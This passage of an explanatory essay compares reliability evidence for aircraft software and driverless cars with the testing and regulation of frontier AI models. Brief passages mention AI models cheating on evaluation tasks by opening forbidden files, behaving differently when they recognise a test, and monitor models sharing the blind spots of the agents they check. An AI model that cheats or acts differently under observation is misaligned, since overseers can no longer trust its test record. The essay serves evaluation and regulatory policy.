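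One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix but on fewer than 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would show up so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

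Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority's output. If each version is wrong once in a million inputs and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Testing can't rule out these joint failures either. If the versions fail together once in ten million hours, a tester could run them for 100 years and probably never see it.

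AI developers who use one model to check another face the same difficulty. Suppose an agent issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 tasks and a second model misses 1% of dangerous commands. If their errors are independent, a dangerous command will get through once in 100,000 tasks. But if both models learned from similar text, the second may miss the same dangerous commands that the first issues, and the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Running both models together on many tasks would reveal only a large overlap in their errors.

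Aviation therefore relies heavily on how engineers build the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard, apparently DO-178C for aircraft software, that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Under DO-178C, developers write down what the program must do, trace the code back to those requirements and test every decision in the most critical parts. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, also want mathematical proof, which is practical only if engineers keep the design simple enough to analyse.

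These methods are hard to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote its parameters to meet a list of requirements. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) argues that even the most capable models can't be trusted without human supervision where failures would hurt people. He wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neurosymbolic systems for such uses.

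Aviation's methods could still help with the harness, because an engineer can check that its permission settings work. Working settings would limit the damage from failures that testing missed, but they wouldn't make the model's medical advice more accurate.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the closest example of a deep-learning system that needs outside permission. In California, a company must have state permits before it can carry paying passengers without a driver.

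In 2016 the RAND Corporation calculated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars were safe. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the RAND report, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same figure. In the report itself, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive enough miles.

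Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to company figures in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). That is almost exactly RAND's distance, but Waymo covered much of it while running a taxi service. Regulators had to allow the cars on the roads before this much evidence existed, and passengers and other road users bore the risk in the meantime.

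The record also includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another car, which left the scene. Few people would blame Waymo's software for that, but a tester counting failures has to decide in advance whether to include such crashes.

The latest peer-reviewed crash data are more informative about injuries than about deaths. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers on similar roads (the reported range of 87% to 99% is presumably a 95% confidence interval). They also did better on crashes with suspected serious injuries, and the study found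 no type of crash in which they did significantly worse. But Waymo conducted the study and supplied the mileage data.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked Waymo's claims with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, which they have submitted to a journal, they read the written reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where there were few data.

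Two groups using different methods found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do. But the study period included no driverless trips on freeways, and the researchers had to judge for themselves which crashes to count. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person.

Injury figures need care because many driverless cars are empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of fairly serious crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure rose to 44% when he counted only driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Fewer injuries are good for public health even when the cars are empty, but they are little evidence of how safe a passenger would be.

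The IIHS study still had too little evidence to support a conclusion about deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, while human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 per 100 million miles. A car as dangerous as those drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes in 50 million miles.

### What made the cars safer

Waymo's results are good evidence that a system built around neural networks can become reliable enough for some dangerous work, but they don't show that scaling alone can achieve this. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) mentions that the cars combine laser sensors, radar and cameras, and drive only in mapped areas. People at a remote centre can also advise a car that gets stuck.

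Waymo also chooses where its cars operate. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service while it worked on how the cars handle construction sites, although federal records showed no crashes at such sites in Phoenix.

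An AI company could copy this approach by offering an assistant that answered only questions about medicines in a pharmacists' database and passed other questions to a person. Testers could then draw questions from a known range. They would learn little from these tests about a general chatbot built on the same model, just as a car's good record on Phoenix's streets doesn't show how it would drive through snow in Chicago.

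Even a narrow system can meet conditions that its record doesn't cover. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the street because the traffic lights were out. Carchidi reports that the remote staff appeared overwhelmed and that the company halted service for the day. Because these failures had a common cause, they weren't independent, and a fleet might drive millions of miles without one and then have dozens in an evening.

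### Why frontier models are harder to test

Testers of AI models have one advantage over testers of aircraft: they can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could show extreme reliability in about 16 months. They also warned that checking an output often takes longer than producing it. A pharmacist who needed two minutes to check each answer about medicines would take 1,000 hours to check 30,000 answers.

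A large company can afford a test of 30,000 questions, but choosing the questions is harder. The rule of three applies only if they are a random sample of what users will ask, and users change what they ask when they find out what a model can do. Some users also try to make it fail. An attacker who finds one wording that gets past a model's safeguards will use it repeatedly, so a failure that was one in a million in testing may become common.

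Approval also applies to a particular version. Further training, a new harness or more computing time per answer can change a model's behaviour, so clean trials of the old version may not show that the new one is reliable. For example, GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on banking support, although the two had the same overall score. Repeating the full test after every update would be expensive, so a regulator would have to decide which changes were large enough to require it. Waymo also changes its software, but the task of driving stays much the same, while a new version of a frontier model may be able to do things that the old test did not cover.

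Benchmarks contain mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which models fix software bugs. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that wrote only correct code might still fail about one in six. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which can inflate scores.

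Such mistakes in a benchmark's answer key matter more when a tester wants to certify a strong model than when she compares two weak ones. If 1% of the key is wrong, she can't use the benchmark to show that a model is 99.9% reliable unless she checks every failure herself. She would also have to check the successes, in case the model had matched a wrong answer.

Cheating creates a similar problem. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It succeeds legitimately in 50, fails in 30 and cheats in 20, perhaps by finding the answer in a file it should not have opened. Its success rate is 50% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if she counts it as success and 62.5% if she leaves those attempts out. In June 2026 METR had three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider them robust.

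Whether to count cheating as success or failure depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone hiring a programmer should count it as failure, but someone worried about a model's ability to do damage may want to count it as success, since breaking into a file takes skill. A single published score can't serve both purposes, and a law that set a threshold would have to specify which score it applied to.

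Models can recognise some tests and behave differently during them, so a clean test record may show only how a model behaves when it detects a test.

### Evaluators, monitoring and incident reports

Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, as Amodei proposes, would help with several of these problems. They could check the training data to see whether a model was trained on a test, read transcripts for signs of cheating, and find out when a company changes a model after approval. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would embed such evaluators in the companies, and Microsoft has suggested a similar arrangement. But even an embedded evaluator would need 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

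Monitoring a system after release provides far more trials, and they come from real use. If patients ask a chatbot a million questions a day, it answers 30,000 in less than 45 minutes. The company then has to find the wrong answers, because patients may not notice them. Pharmacists could check a random sample of answers with patients' names removed.

Monitoring works well for frequent, limited failures but is much less useful for a permanent loss of control, since the first failure may be the loss of control itself. Tests can still find dangerous abilities, and a clean record over many ordinary tasks is mildly reassuring, but neither can show that the chance of a rare catastrophe is very small. Amodei's case therefore depends more than Marcus's on limiting what a system can do if the tests are wrong.

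Incident reports can reveal problems that a company's own monitoring misses. American companies have had to report driverless crashes to the federal government since 2021, but not how many miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that without this data from other companies, it's impossible to know how common their crashes are. IIHS president David Harkey thinks the federal system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

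The number of driverless-car incidents can mislead in either direction if it isn't considered alongside the number of miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the two in California. Incidents rose very slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, but neither trend was statistically significant.

Even good reporting rules leave researchers with a lot of work. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents because companies had filed duplicates and updates, and then read the descriptions, which companies write themselves, one by one. Jang used a language model to classify, from these descriptions, whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. In 46% of the crashes where another part of the record named a police agency, the model classified the crash as not reportable and the description didn't mention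 the police.

A regulator of AI could avoid some of this work by making companies report incidents and the number of runs on standard forms from the start. According to the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, rules made too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Data from the forms could ease this dilemma.

### Who bears the burden of proof

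The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as short tests of a strict limit nearly always are. Suppose a law sets a maximum failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and a tester has time for 1,000 trials and sees no failures. The tester can conclude only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the limit. A developer that had to prove the model safe would need another 29,000 trials without a failure before releasing it.

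Putting the burden on developers gives them a reason to pay for those trials and to design systems that are easier to test. It also means rejecting some good systems. If the test is 30,000 trials with no failures allowed, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, will still fail the test about a quarter of the time. A longer test that allowed a few failures would reject fewer good systems but cost more. Such testing might be worth the money for an agent that prescribes medicines without supervision, but it would be a waste for a system that only suggests recipes.

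A developer cannot prove by testing that a general-purpose model is reliable for everything people might ask of it. A regulator could instead require proof of a narrower claim, such as an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for questions about a listed set of medicines, and allow other uses only under supervision. It could then extend permission as evidence from real use accumulated, as regulators have done for driverless cars. This approach works only if early failures are small enough to learn from.

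Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, doubts that testing will achieve much by itself. Broadband Breakfast quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, and the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian. California used its power to suspend Cruise's driverless permits that month, although outsiders didn't have the mileage data to work out whether Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers. By contrast, METR could study the attack on Hugging Face in detail but had no power to make OpenAI change anything.

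A power to act can also be too blunt, and officials may hesitate to use it against a popular product. Legislators could reduce both problems by setting the consequences of test results in advance. For example, if a chatbot's measured error rate on questions about medicines rose above a set limit, the law could bar it from answering them until its developer had fixed the fault and an outside tester had checked the new version.
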